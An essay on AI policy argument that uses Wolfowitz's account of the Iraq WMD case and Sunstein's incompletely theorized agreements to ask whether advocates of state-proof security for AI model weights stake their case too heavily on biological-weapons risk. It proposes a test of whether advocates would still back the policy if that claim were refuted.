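In spring 2003, soon after the United States invaded Iraq, Deputy Secretary of Defence Paul Wolfowitz told Vanity Fair why the government had stressed weapons of mass destruction. Officials had settled on the weapons "for bureaucratic reasons" because they were "the one reason everyone could agree on", according to the article as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *What Wolfowitz Really Said*. Some press reports took this as an admission that the weapons were a pretext.

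Wolfowitz's answer is fuller in the Pentagon's transcript, which CNN (2003) showed on air. He called the weapons the core reason but said there had always been three fundamental concerns: the weapons, Iraq's support for terrorism, and its criminal treatment of its own people. Sam Tanenhaus, who wrote the article, replied that the transcript itself contained many reasons, and contrasted this with what the public had been told.

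Wolfowitz explained himself further on 28 May in the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Interview with Karen DeYoung, Washington Post* (2003). He said intelligence agencies had argued about Iraq's role in terrorism but hardly at all about its weapons. He denied that the government had oversold the danger and called the assessment one of the most widely shared he knew of.

By his own account, Wolfowitz stressed the weapons partly because his colleagues agreed about them, and he also believed the claim. A person can therefore choose a reason for its appeal and still believe it. But the claim was false. Inspectors never found the stockpiles, and the agreement that made the argument useful had hidden how weak the evidence was. Many people then distrusted the government's other reasons and its later statements about weapons elsewhere.

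The comparison between Iraq and AI has clear limits. The government was justifying a war, which killed a great many people and could not be undone, while a company can close a data centre. The claim about Iraq's stockpiles concerned what existed in 2003, whereas the biological argument is a forecast of what people might do with a stolen model. The public could not inspect the intelligence on Iraq, but it can read several trials of biological uplift, including disappointing ones. One government chose the public case for war, while weight security has separate supporters who disagree in print. Iraq is still useful for a narrower lesson, that wide agreement about a danger is a poor substitute for evidence and that a policy with several reasons can lose public support when the reason the public heard fails.

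### When people may agree for different reasons

People who support a policy don't all need to have the same reason. In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often agree on a decision while disagreeing about the principles behind it. Some want to protect endangered species because they think people have duties to nature, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without settling which view is right. Sunstein thought such agreements help people with deep disagreements to live together and to show respect for one another's beliefs.

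People could support weight security for different reasons. A biologist who fears a pandemic, an official who fears China and a researcher who fears losing control of AI could all vote to build the same secure data centre, and nobody is deceived if each gives their own reason.

A bundled case, though, works only for someone who accepts enough of its reasons to outweigh the cost, while the members of a coalition may each accept only one. Suppose again that SL5 costs 10 units. If the biologist, the official and the researcher each value their own reason at 12 and the others at nothing, all three should support it. If each values their own reason at 4 and the others at nothing, none of them should, even though the three figures add up to 12.

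Agreement on the decision also doesn't prevent later disputes. The biologist might close the centre once free models offer the same help, while the official would keep it open. Sunstein's account explains why they could vote together the first time, but they would have to argue about their reasons when the funding came up for renewal.

The practice is harder to defend when one person has several reasons and states only the most popular, because that creates pressure to exaggerate it. In the earlier example, biology supplied 4 of the 13 units of benefit and SL5 cost 10, so an advocate who mentions only biology has to claim that it is worth more than 10 to justify SL5.

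Citing only biology also makes the policy fragile. If a new trial halved the biological benefit to 2, the true total would fall from 13 to 11, still above SL5's cost of 10. But a public that had heard only about biology would compare 2 with 10 and object to the spending. If the advocate then brought up hacking, the public might dismiss it as an excuse because it came up only after the first reason had failed.

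The dispute over 1a3orn's essay shows that such distrust can spread even among allies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. In the movement's forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, one reader argued that if 1a3orn was right, the funder had either supervised its research badly or deliberately produced propaganda, and that neither deserved the movement's support. The reader was unsure whether to accept the whole accusation but thought it would be wrong to say nothing about it.

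Putting biological risk first because it persuades can also produce the wrong rules. Lawmakers who think the problem is amateurs with pathogens may require better filters and security against criminals, and a company could meet those requirements while a foreign state copied its weights. If the real worry is China, a law written around biology would not protect the research methods that China would also want, and might exempt a model that is poor at biology but excellent at hacking.

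### A test for advocates

How we judge an advocate's case depends on whether they would still want state-proof security if good evidence refuted the biological claim, and on whether they have said so.

| If the biological claim were refuted | The advocate has said so | The advocate has not said so |
|---|---|---|
| They would still want SL5 | An open case with other reasons, which people can check | Convenient framing, because people are judging a reason that doesn't decide the matter |
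| They would drop SL5 | A case that stands or falls with biology | An unclear case, in which any other reasons listed may be padding |

The test is whether advocates are honest about their reasons, so passing or failing it doesn't show whether their policy is good. They don't have to list every reason in every speech. A biologist at a conference on pandemics can talk only about pandemics, as long as they don't claim that nothing else matters to them and would give the same account of their reasons to anyone who asked.

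Most of the public calls for state-level protection do well on the first row because they rest on China, cyber capability or national security in general. IFP's case would change very little without the biological argument, and Harjas's objection to racing ahead with insecure models would still stand. The accusation of convenient framing is therefore weak against them, though it may hold against campaigners for other AI rules.

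Anthropic was unusually direct about its 2025 protections, saying it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That comes close to meeting the test, although "might" is not a commitment, and a company would have commercial reasons to keep much of the security anyway. Clinton's remark in 2023 that the company worried about a powerful technology spreading suggests that these weapons were never its only concern.

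Advocates can make their answers more credible by naming in advance a result that would change their minds, such as a trial in which trained teams do as well with a free model as with the best closed one. 1a3orn said that restrictions on open models would be less worrying if safety campaigners could credibly promise to push for limits that loosened over time, but doubted that they would, because regulators rarely give up a power. A law with an expiry date would partly address that doubt without requiring trust in the campaigners.

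Opponents should also say whether they would support SL5 if a trial showed that stolen models greatly help trained teams make new weapons, or whether they object to the cost, the secrecy or the government's role whatever the biology shows. One supporter of open models admitted in the replies to *Propaganda or Science* that denying AI's usefulness for biological weapons is "ultimately a losing argument", since AI is becoming useful for almost everything. They wanted evidence that AI helps weapons makers more than it helps other people. Another reader thought it better to ask whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Opposing a rule on either ground is more honest than insisting that the danger can't exist.

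Before voting on a bill to protect model weights, a legislator could ask witnesses at a hearing whether they would still support it if there were no biological risk. If a witness who has spoken only about pathogens says yes, because of hacking, the legislator should ask for evidence on hacking and write that danger into the bill. If the witness says no, the biological benefit alone has to exceed the bill's whole cost.
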